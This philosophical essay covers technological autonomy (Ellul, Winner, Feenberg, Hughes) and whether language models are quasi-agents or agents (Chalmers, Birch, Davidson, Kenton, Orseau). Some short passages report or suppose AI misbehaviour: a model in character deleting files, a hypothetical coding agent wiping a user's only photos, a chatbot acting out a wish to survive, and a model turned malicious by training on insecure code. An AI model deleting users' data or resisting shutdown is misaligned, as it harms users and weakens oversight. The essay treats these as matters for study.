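In his own position, critical theory, Feenberg agrees with the substantivists that technology carries values but denies that it always carries the same ones. Weapons and medicines can both be efficient, but a society that puts its effort into weapons is very different from one that puts it into medicines. People can therefore choose between ways of life by choosing between technologies, though this is different from choosing between hammers. Whether to allow private guns, for example, is a choice about what sort of place to live in, and no individual gun owner can make it.

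Some authors fit the grid awkwardly. Marx believed that technology serves basic needs, but Winner quotes passages where Marx describes the factory as a mechanical monster and the workers as its appendages. Winner sounds like a substantivist when he writes about reverse adaptation, but he also says that the trouble with modern technology is that it is badly made. People could presumably have made it better, which puts Winner closer to Feenberg than to Ellul.

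### Things that shape action without intending to

The French sociologist Bruno Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also belong in the grid's bottom row, though neither thinks technology has escaped its makers' control. Latour's best-known example is the speed bump. A council that wants drivers to slow down outside a school could station a police officer there or lay a concrete ridge across the road. Drivers slow down either way, but with the ridge they do it to protect their suspension, so the concrete does part of the officer's job without intending anything.

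Latour also rejected the slogan about guns that Pitt used, along with the opposite slogan that guns do the killing. A man who goes out to frighten his neighbour may end up shooting him if he has a gun. In Latour's view, the man and the gun form a new combination whose aims may differ from those of the man alone, so it's a mistake to attribute the action to only one of them.

Verbeek applied a similar idea to ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan presents the foetus as a patient in its own right and can show signs of conditions such as Down's syndrome, so expectant parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They can refuse the scan, but that is also a decision, and one their grandparents did not have to make.

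The speed bump is a fairly easy case for the instrumental view because, like the bench with bars across it, it carries out a council's purpose. Ultrasound is a harder case because the doctors who introduced it wanted to see inside the womb and can hardly have planned to change what it is like to expect a child. But technology can shape people's actions without escaping their control. A council can dig up its speed bump, and a health service can change which scans it offers and what it tells parents about them. Latour and Verbeek give good reasons to reject the idea that technology is neutral, but hardly any to believe that it is autonomous.

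### Whether designs could have been different

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the early bicycle to argue that inventions don't follow a single path, as they should if Ellul was right that the most efficient method wins by itself. In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg recounts that the name "bicycle" originally covered two machines. Sportsmen rode one with a huge front wheel, which was fast and easy to fall off. People who wanted to get somewhere preferred the "safety", with two wheels of the same size. The two shared the roads for years before the safety won. Neither was a stage in the development of the other, although the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy early attempt at the safety.

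Pinch and Bijker also described how the purpose of a part can change as a technology develops. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists, who didn't mind being shaken, laughed at it. Then riders who used it started winning races, and it became a way to go faster.

This weakens Ellul's argument more than it may seem to, because a method can only be efficient for a particular purpose. While cyclists disagreed about what a bicycle was for, there was no fact about which design was most efficient, so efficiency couldn't have settled the matter. Ellul came close to conceding this. In a passage that Winner quotes, he says that when people abandon a method that is excellent from one point of view, it is because the method is less efficient from another. But then somebody has to decide which point of view matters. The surgeons could choose an operation from the hospital's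 figures only because everyone had already agreed to count deaths and days in bed. If one operation had been safer and the other much cheaper, they would have had to debate which mattered more.

A more recent case suggests that users sometimes decide what a technology is for. In the 1980s, the French telephone company gave its subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, to search databases. Feenberg found that many of them used it mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, often about sex. The company had lost control of its invention to its customers.

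The bicycle and the Minitel were both new at the time, however, and the American historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technical system is fairly open to social influence while it is young. He thought an old system has acquired what he called momentum and shapes society more than society shapes it. By then it has expensive factories and equipment, trained staff, and whole firms and university departments that exist to serve it.

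Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, the firm BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at very high pressure. When the war ended, it had engineers with a rare skill and far too little work for them. They applied the skill to making wood alcohol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with natural oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which now included BASF, accepted a price guarantee from the new Nazi government. Hughes thought that the firm's commitment to the process helped to explain the bargain. Managers could have chosen differently at each step, but the very large factory they already had influenced their choices.

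"Momentum" is a well-chosen word, since a heavy moving object is hard but not impossible to stop. Hughes's point limits what the bicycle example can prove, but it does not bring determinism back.

### Whether the lost control is political

Feenberg thinks that people can regain control even of an old system, and that the obstacle is political. His evidence is the British debate over the Factory Bill of 1844, in which Lord Ashley wanted to limit the working hours of women and children. The mill owners and their spokesman, Sir James Graham, replied that the machinery made child labour necessary. Graham called limiting hours "fatal". He and the owners argued that with shorter hours the machines would wear out before the owners recovered their cost, wages would fall, and foreign manufacturers would overtake them.

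Parliament regulated anyway, and children gradually left the mills without the predicted disaster. Factories got more work out of shorter days. Children went to school instead and later started work with more skill, which engineers took for granted when they designed new machines. The requirement that the owners had attributed to the technology came from the way they were running it.

This is good evidence against a rigid technological imperative, but it has limits. Britain was well ahead of its industrial rivals in 1844 and could take a risk that a weaker country might not have dared. The law also restored control only over how people worked in factories. By the middle of the century, Parliament could no more have given up steam-powered industry than Winner's imagined society could give up electricity.

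Feenberg concludes that someone usually controls technical choices, but not the public. Company directors, generals and professional bodies decide how cities grow and what work is like, and he wants citizens to share in those decisions. He compares technology to the economy, which people once thought followed fixed laws but governments now expect to influence. He grants that citizen participation is a "problematic hope", since most voters don't know or care enough about technical design to take part in it.

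The economist Seymour Melman put the political objection more bluntly, writing in a passage Winner quotes that people may be captives, "but only of other men." Melman feared that talk of runaway weapons would stop people from looking for the officials who were ordering them. Winner accepts that this danger is real, but he also remarks that he has never met a bureaucrat or expert who didn't complain of having no real power. That is weak evidence, because powerful people have good reason to deny their power, but it is hard to believe that all of them were lying.

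### Whether "autonomous" is a figure of speech

Winner writes of systems that seek missions and discover crises, and by a system he means the people in it as well as the equipment. In one of his examples, NASA had done what the country asked when it put astronauts on the moon. It then proposed a space shuttle, journeys to other planets and colonies on asteroids. According to Winner, the basic argument each time was that the nation shouldn't let such a team fall apart.

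One can explain all this without a system that wants anything. Engineers wanted to keep their jobs, aerospace firms needed contracts, and the firms' home cities depended on them. The same thing can happen without advanced technology. In the 1950s, a vaccine brought polio under control in the United States, and the charity that had paid for much of the research, now called the March of Dimes, took up birth defects instead of closing down. Winner counts organisations as a kind of technology, so he could welcome the comparison, but it suggests that reverse adaptation has as much to do with large organisations as with machines.

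Something that consists entirely of human choices can still be literally outside the control of the people making them. A traffic jam is the result of drivers deciding when to brake, yet it can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and it would do the same with different drivers. Similarly, calling a technology autonomous can mean that it would develop in much the same way whoever held the important posts. This factual claim can be false. It seems true of the school tests, because almost any teacher in that position would have prepared pupils for them, but it may be false of BASF, where a more cautious board might have stopped trying to make petrol from coal.

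But people acting together can sometimes change what no individual can, as with the town built around the car, and Parliament did so in the mills. Ellul's claim that technique obeys its own laws requires that people could not change its course even by acting together, and the evidence for that is poor. The weaker claim is much better supported. It is most worrying where no authority stands over all the parties, as between rival states, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe locates the pressure to adopt new technology there.

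In this weaker sense, a plain chatbot could become as autonomous as the most capable AI agent, since the argument doesn't depend on what the software does by itself. On Hughes's view, the technology's age would matter more. Generative AI has been in wide use only since the end of 2022, so schools, employers and governments should still have considerable influence over its form, but this is also when they know least about what to ask for. The British writer David Collingridge argued in 1980 that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and that by the time the harms are obvious, changing it has become slow and expensive.

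## The case that generative AI is a quasi-agent

Ellul and Winner were concerned with technology as a whole, so they had little reason to ask what any single machine was doing. Harari and Margaryan disagree about single systems. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers takes a position between theirs in his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that chatbots are quasi-agents whether or not they have minds. In the announcement for a May 2026 lecture, he described language models as "at least quasi-agents", leaving open the possibility that they are more than that.

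Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers on why he took up the subject. Hundreds of people have emailed Chalmers after talking to a language model for weeks or months. They often say that a new being with a name and projects of its own has emerged from the conversation, and many are convinced that it is conscious. One can doubt these claims and still wonder what they were talking to, because something answered them, took account of what they had told it and kept up a recognisable manner.

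### The intentional stance

Chalmers's definition borrows from an older idea, which is easiest to see in chess. Suppose a woman is playing against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She could calculate how charge will flow through the chips or follow the code line by line, but either would take far too long. She can get an answer much faster by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then looking for its best move. If she has left her queen undefended, she can be fairly sure that the program will take it.

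The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of or whether it feels anything. Dennett later told a story about a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet the program had no rule about bringing the queen out early; the habit came from its other rules working together.

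Someone can find this stance useful without thinking that the program really has beliefs. Interpretivists go further and hold that the chess program does have some beliefs, if only about chess. According to Chalmers, most philosophers don't think that the right sort of behaviour is enough for belief. Ned Block gave a well-known reason. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It would talk as intelligently as a person, but few people would say that it believed what it said.

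### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Chalmers wanted the convenience of interpretivism without having to defend it. He therefore kept the interpretivist's definition and changed the word that it defines:

- Interpretivism: a system *believes* that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p.
- Quasi-interpretivism: a system *quasi-believes* that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p.

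The first statement is a theory about belief and may be false, whereas the second only introduces a new word, so it could turn out to be useless but can't be false. Quasi-desire works the same way. Chalmers adds that the interpretation must follow an appropriate scheme. Without a restriction like this, a stone would count as having a quasi-desire to stay where it is.

An agent, in the ordinary sense, does what it believes will get it what it desires. A quasi-agent is a system whose behavior can be explained in the same way by quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chalmers's example is a language model helping him with a puzzle. If it quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be most helpful, then, other things being equal, it will give that solution. An engineer can likewise ask whether the programming agent Codex quasi-believes that it is writing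 for Linux or for Windows, and use the answer to predict which commands it will use without first settling what belief is.

People who disagree about whether AI systems have minds can therefore agree that a system is a quasi-agent. Margaryan can accept that Codex has quasi-intentions and still deny that it has intentions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who have argued that language models may have real minds, can also accept that Codex has quasi-intentions.

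### Quasi-others and unequal partners

Philosophers had used the prefix "quasi-" for machines before. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the American philosopher Don Ihde used the term "quasi-other" for a technology that people deal with as something facing them, unlike a pair of glasses, which they look through. Someone playing a computer game feels they are competing against something, and a driver may call a car spirited, as a rider would a horse. Ihde thought the machine was more than an object to these people but less of an other than an animal, which can disobey and not just break down.

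Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel developed a related idea, quasi-sociality, for things that people and machines do together. Theories of joint action usually require each partner to have intentions and to know about the other's. But a father and his two-year-old can build a tower of blocks together even though the father does nearly all the planning and the child could not describe the plan. Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest that a person and an AI system can also act jointly, with the person supplying most of the social understanding. This describes a long session with a chatbot better than Margaryan allows when she says that collaboration requires parties of similar status. But the comparison doesn't show that the machine wants anything, as the child does when he wants the tower to stay up.

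A third idea concerns speech. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use "quasi-testimony" for machine output that feels like testimony to the user and that people expect to be true. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) considers whether a chatbot might similarly offer a quasi-apology, one that its user makes believe is an apology. Both notions depend partly on how the user regards the machine, but Chalmers's notion of quasi-desire does not. A chess program would quasi-desire to win even if its opponent thought of it as a box of switches, because the test is whether someone *could* predict its moves by treating it as wanting to win.

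### Finding the quasi-agent

If a chatbot has quasi-beliefs, it should be possible to say what has them. Millions of people may be using the same model at once, and "ChatGPT" could refer to the model, the computers it runs on or the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists five conditions that Chalmers looks for in a candidate. It must really take in the user's words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, actually have the ones that people ascribe to it, and be a single unified system.

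There are three objections to treating the model itself, the obvious candidate, as the quasi-agent. First, a model is a mathematical function, which does nothing until a computer runs it. Second, the model doesn't change during a conversation, whereas what the user is talking to seems to learn her name. Third, a model's behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single character fits it. For example, it may argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in another.

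The next candidate is the hardware, since a chip running the model is at least a physical thing that does something. But a provider may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, and each machine may be handling many other people's conversations at the same time. If the hardware were the quasi-agent, the user would have talked to three quasi-agents without noticing, and each would have been talking to many other people at once.

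A virtual instance avoids this problem. It is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates the idea with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping basket, which keeps its contents while the shopper browses, even if different computers handle it from one minute to the next.

Chalmers nearly settles on that answer, but some services switch models mid-conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower model that does more intermediate working. The user notices at most a delay. He therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. He compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work from those of the rest of their lives. One body then has two streams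 of memory, and Chalmers is inclined to count each stream separately. On this view, a user who opens a new chat with nothing carried over is talking to a new quasi-agent.

Congdon thinks a thread lasts for one token at most. His reason is that engineers could, in principle, have two different models take turns, with one producing the odd-numbered tokens and the other the even-numbered ones. He hasn't tried this, but he expects the text would still make sense. If it did, though, we could still predict it from the same beliefs and desires, and a quasi-agent requires nothing more. A harder case is an AI agent whose program replaces a long transcript with a shorter substitute, so that the next instance receives only part of the history. Chalmers could loosen his definition to allow this, since people forget things too, but then he would have to say how much a thread can lose before it becomes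 a different one.

### Birch on the persisting interlocutor

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through a conversation with a chatbot in the way users suppose. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes him at length: "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". Ten exchanges might involve ten data centres, and many models also send different inputs to different sub-networks. Birch allows that a single run of the model might involve some momentary mental state. He denies that anything links these moments closely enough to make a lasting individual, because only the text passes between them, as if a new doctor had taken over a patient with only the clinical notes to go on. He expects that millions of people will soon credit their chatbots with humanlike minds because of the illusion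 that a single individual persists through the conversation.

Keeling and Street first question the doctor analogy, since two copies of a model are exactly alike and two doctors are not. If the new doctor had exactly the old one's memories and temperament, it would be reasonable to say that the old doctor's mental life had continued. They admit that this helps only where the same model handles every step, so they also offer a more ambitious reply. They think the character arises between the user and the machinery, as each adjusts to what the other is likely to say, and not inside the machinery, where Birch looks for it. On this view, the record of the conversation holds the character together, however many data centres are involved.

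Keeling and Street support this with Dennett's later idea of a real pattern, which is a regularity that lets someone describe a thing more briefly than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider moves across the grid. The glider is made up entirely of squares, but anyone who ignores it will struggle to predict what happens next. Keeling and Street think a chatbot character's beliefs and desires are real in the same way. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Attributing opinions to Wilson doesn't help anyone predict what the ball will do, since its weight and the wind explain everything it does.

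Keeling and Street's other example is harder to reconcile with their view. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. An onlooker could predict a good deal by assuming that the Queen has desires, such as wanting the Bard to stop talking. Yet Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind, because the two players' minds explain the game more simply and reliably than four minds would, counting the characters'. By the same standard, a chatbot's character has no mind if there is a player behind it. Keeling and Street reject the idea that there is one, and the variety of the model's behaviour gives them some support. Nobody has found one coherent set of wishes that explains everything a model produces, in the way that Roberta's wish for an entertaining evening explains her playing the Queen.

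Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing to how the models work. As a model processes each token, it stores a set of numbers that later steps use, and these hold much more information than the word itself. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the step that handles the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of the stored information looks like a plan. When researchers gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme, they found that a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the model had begun the second line. That representation then steered the line towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

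If a different model took over after "His hunger", it could not use those stored numbers. It would have to read the text from the start, and it might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model would mean a different mind, if there are minds here at all, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. When the same model moves to another server, it usually rebuilds nearly identical numbers from the transcript. That could give Birch's view some support, since it means the transcript and the model together already determine everything that passes from one step to the next. But the right causal links between its states might be enough for a mind to last, and the rabbit case suggests that such links exist at least within a single reply.

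Chalmers's own claim holds whichever side of this argument is right, because a quasi-agent requires only that the replies fit together as though a mind persisted through the conversation. Birch doubts that a mind does persist, but he doesn't doubt that the replies fit this pattern. Keeling and Street need interpretivism to get from the pattern to a mind, and they assume it for the sake of argument. The thread seems better for predicting what a chatbot will do next, while the virtual instance seems better for looking for mental states inside it.

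### Whether a vacuum cleaner qualifies

Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A Roomba robot vacuum with a map of the flat can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape and desiring to cover it, so it has at least one quasi-belief and one quasi-desire. Congdon objects that we therefore learn little about language models from the term. It would also cover ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions and so could seem to want to know more about them. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes a related objection to interpretivism itself, which he thinks ascribes mental states to far too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids that objection by not claiming that the states are mental, but he still has to answer Congdon by explaining what makes a language model different.

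The difference may lie in how much ascribing beliefs and desires adds to an explanation. Lederman and Mahowald point out that one could in principle explain why a man buys a coffee by describing his cells. It is simpler to say that he wants coffee and believes the café sells it, and the cellular account isn't accurate enough to justify its extra length. Ascribing desires to a Roomba simplifies almost nothing. "It covers the area on its map and returns to the charger when the battery is low" is about as short as any explanation based on desires and predicts its behavior at least as well. Similarly, anyone who knows ELIZA's handful of rules can predict its replies better than someone who thinks it is curious, especially when the user types nonsense.

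The chess program does better, because ascribing desires to it saves its opponent an enormous amount of work, but this is true only at chess. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her son is allergic to nuts, then asks for a birthday menu, a shopping list and a note in Italian for a waiter. Anyone who ascribes to the chatbot a belief that the boy is allergic and a desire to keep him safe can predict something about all three replies, and about its response if she proposes marzipan. No short rule about words would allow these predictions. The ascribed belief also changes when she adds that the allergy was a misdiagnosis. A language model therefore differs from a Roomba in the range of its quasi-beliefs, how flexibly they respond to new information and how much they help with prediction. These differences are large, but they are all matters of degree, and Congdon wanted a difference in kind.

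The Roomba is a quasi-agent, yet it is as much a mere tool as the dishwasher. So showing that an AI system is a quasi-agent doesn't show that it is more than a mere tool. That depends on how much the user's instructions leave open, as with the AI agent sorting an inbox.

Rich quasi-beliefs are not strong evidence of real beliefs, either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that developers train language models to reproduce the way people talk and think, so imitation could explain a model's behaviour in a way that it couldn't explain an animal's. A chatbot learned to write about being in pain from people who had been in pain, whereas a dog didn't learn to yelp and hold up its paw by copying other dogs. This weakens the inference from behaviour to mind, but it doesn't affect the quasi-beliefs, because a good imitation of someone who believes the boy is allergic will also leave out the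 marzipan.

### Role play

Imitation suggests another objection. Congdon observes that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". If he tells it to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code, it stops acting as a friendly assistant. He thinks states that one sentence can reverse are better described as predictions that depend heavily on context. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for critics' broader argument that a model's humanlike behaviour is too fragile to justify ascribing a mind to it.

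In 2023, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues developed a systematic comparison between a language model and an actor who can play almost any part and improvises the script. On their account, a chatbot says "I want to help" because the helpful assistant in its script would say that. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind throughout, but the chatbot apparently had none, so the plausible interpretation that it was thinking of a particular object was wrong.

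That is a real limit, but it may be a reason to ascribe different beliefs to the chatbot. Someone who repeats the last step will soon stop saying that the chatbot has an object in mind and say instead that it keeps its answers consistent. People revise their views of each other in the same way, as when they discover that a confident guide is making up the dates. Chalmers's general answer is that language models are consistent enough, in enough areas, to be interpreted as having quasi-beliefs, and that they lack quasi-beliefs where they aren't consistent.

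A model playing a bank robber still has to get right what a vault is and which way the door opens, so playing a villain is less of a reversal than it sounds. The biggest change is in what the model seems to want. Beckmann and Butlin report some evidence that the change goes deeper. In one experiment, an internal signal that tracked which tasks a model preferred was weak for writing a phishing email when the model was being a helpful assistant, and strong when it had taken on an evil character. In another, a signal for whether a statement was true also depended on the character. An actor playing Othello still knows that Desdemona is innocent while his character believes she is guilty, but it is less clear that a model keeps a view of its own while playing a character.

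On the other hand, the characters a model plays seem to be fewer and more stable than the comparison with an actor suggests. Researchers had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, Gemma 2, four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation between characters. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, with the default assistant at the librarian's end. When other researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training appears to have pushed the model towards an evil character it could already play.

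Beckmann and Butlin therefore suggest two more candidates for the individual behind the words. One is a persona within a single conversation, and the other is a persona across every conversation in which the model adopts it. If either is right, the prompt in Congdon's villain example replaced one quasi-agent with another rather than reversing anyone's beliefs. That resolves the inconsistency, but it also means that a user can accidentally change whom she is talking to.

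It may not matter much in practice whether a model is only playing a harmful character or really has harmful intentions. An actor who plays a poisoner has only coloured water in the bottle, but a model with access to a computer can really delete files while playing a character who deletes them. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot acting out a wish to survive could do as much harm as a person who really had one.

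## Whether something without a mind can be an agent

If a model deletes files while playing a character, its user has lost the files. Whether the model acted, in the sense that people act, is a separate question. A gale that takes the roof off a shed may do the same damage as a neighbour who tears it off, but only the neighbour has acted.

### Action as the result of beliefs and desires

The standard account of the difference comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. His best-known example is a man who comes home and flips a switch. In doing so he turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson thought this was a single event with several descriptions. The man didn't alert the prowler intentionally, but it was still something he did, because the same event was intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning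 on the light. A sneeze is not an action, because the person sneezing didn't mean to do it under any description.

Davidson held that an event is intentional because of its causes. The man wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would produce it, and this desire and belief together made his hand move. The desire and belief also have to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His desire and belief caused the fall, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right way.

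Suppose Codex, the programming agent, frees up disk space by deleting a folder that held the only copy of the user's wedding photographs. If it wanted to free up space and believed that deleting the folder would do so, then on Davidson's theory destroying the photographs was its action, though not an intentional one. If it has no beliefs or desires, its part in the loss is more like that of a storm.

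On the standard theory, only something with a mind can be an agent. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for calling machines agents but assume that machines can act. The complaint is fair, but the standard theory has an awkward consequence if, as Davidson thought, only creatures with language have beliefs: a sheepdog heading off a ewe wouldn't be acting. Most people would rather drop the language condition, but then they need another way to tell which things have beliefs.

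### Agency at a level of description

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders dropped the requirement of a mind altogether. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it has three features:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
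- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A thermostat is interactive but not adaptable, because the rule that links the temperature to the boiler stays as the manufacturer set it. A spam filter could have all three features if it sorts each message as it arrives, deletes old junk every night, and revises its rule for spotting junk when the user corrects it.

Floridi and Sanders add that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine for playing noughts and crosses from about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads. Each box stood for a position, and a bead drawn from it at random gave the next move. When the machine lost, Michie removed the beads that had led to the defeat, and when it won, he added more of the beads that had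 led to the win. Someone who saw only the moves would say that the machine changed its way of playing, while someone who also tracked the beads would say that it followed one fixed rule throughout.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this kind of difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders. A program may seem adaptable to its user even though its designer can see that a fixed table controls it. The paper argues that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. But it is unclear why the designer's view should always take precedence. A neuroscientist with a complete enough description of a person's brain might find fixed rules for how it learns, and that person would still be an agent.

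Floridi has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to the abstract of the Moritz College of Law lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he regards AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and has serious consequences without understanding or intention. He calls this separating agency from intelligence. He takes intelligence to include understanding and reasoning as well as skill, so in effect he is saying that an agent needs no mind.

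A critic could object that this test counts too many things as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that someone who reaches for a bicycle has acted, but someone blown into it by the wind has not, and that a system's output isn't automatically an action. They seem to be right, because none of the three features requires a goal, so the spam filter would count as an agent even if it revised its rule at random.

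### Whether the system would adapt

A definition of agency can include goals without requiring a mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does count as an agent, because it would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

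Their worked example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this comes to 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, against 0.3 for going left, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter now usually puts the cheese on the left, so that *q* = 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25.

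Kenton and colleagues use experiments like these to infer which variable is the mouse's decision and which is its goal. The experimenter can separate the goal from the means by breaking the link between them. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

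The thermostat fails this test. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the device keeps running. But the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat isn't an agent but that the thermostat together with its design process is. They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, such a system generally keeps behaving as it did even if its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent by itself, though the training process is.

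Defenders of the tool view should welcome this result, since it attributes the thermostat's apparent purpose to its makers. Whether it also applies to AI agents built on language models is less clear. If a user tells Codex that the usual command for saving a file deletes it on her computer, Codex will probably use a different command. Its weights are as fixed as the thermostat's rule, but its behaviour adapts to information about what its actions do. Someone could reply that the model follows a single fixed policy that takes this information as an input. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes in the diagram.

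*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this into an objection. The same causal model can include separate variables for the mechanisms or leave them out, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions. The paper adds that the procedure is theoretical and that people can't apply it in practice. The objection weakens the procedure more than the idea behind it, because people can find out whether a mouse follows the cheese without agreeing on how to draw the diagram.

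The idea can also tell us something useful about a system that nobody thinks has a mind. Suppose a video site trains a program to recommend whatever gets the most clicks. The program may push viewers towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. To prevent this, earlier researchers proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the viewer predicts instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually build such a model from records of past viewers. If videos had changed those viewers' opinions in a different way, the model would predict different clicks and the program would learn to recommend different videos. So its recommendations still depend on how videos change people's opinions, and in that sense the program is still steering its viewers.

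### Whether a goal explains the behaviour better

Another way to do without minds is to ask which explanation fits a system's behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses. On the device hypothesis, the system simply turns inputs into outputs according to some rule. On the agent hypothesis, it picks its outputs to achieve some goal. If the two hypotheses are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

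*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)].

Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.02 under the agent hypothesis and 0.005 under the device hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is now 0.02 / 0.025, or 0.8. The behaviour is unlikely under both hypotheses, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the result.

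Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that they moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it headed for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They also strongly favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it could have done so in 36, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

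A thermostat is close to the borderline because a mechanical description of it, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as a description of its goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The move-picking network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is a much clearer case of an agent. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, while the goal description is only a few words, "it wants to win".

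This is close to a formula for being a quasi-agent, and like the intentional stance, it depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues say the answer is relative to the observer's background knowledge. It also depends on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle followed the walls of the maze, it was classified as a device, but the only goals considered were the four balloons, so nobody had tested whether its goal was to stay near a wall.

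Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method uses only what a system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The two tests also give different results for AlphaGo's network. If the rules changed so that the loser won, the network would keep making the same moves. It is therefore not an agent by Kenton's test unless its training counts as part of it, but it clearly is one by Orseau's. A follower of Davidson could accept both results and say that neither test is about action, because neither determines whether a belief or a desire caused the moves.

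### Whether an agent has to be alive

Barandiaran and Almendros propose a stricter test, based on living things. Their model agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It meets three conditions that they consider necessary and together sufficient for agency:

- Individuality: the agent produces and maintains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings. The bacterium's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together.
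- Normativity: things go well or badly for the agent by standards that come from its own way of staying in existence. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.
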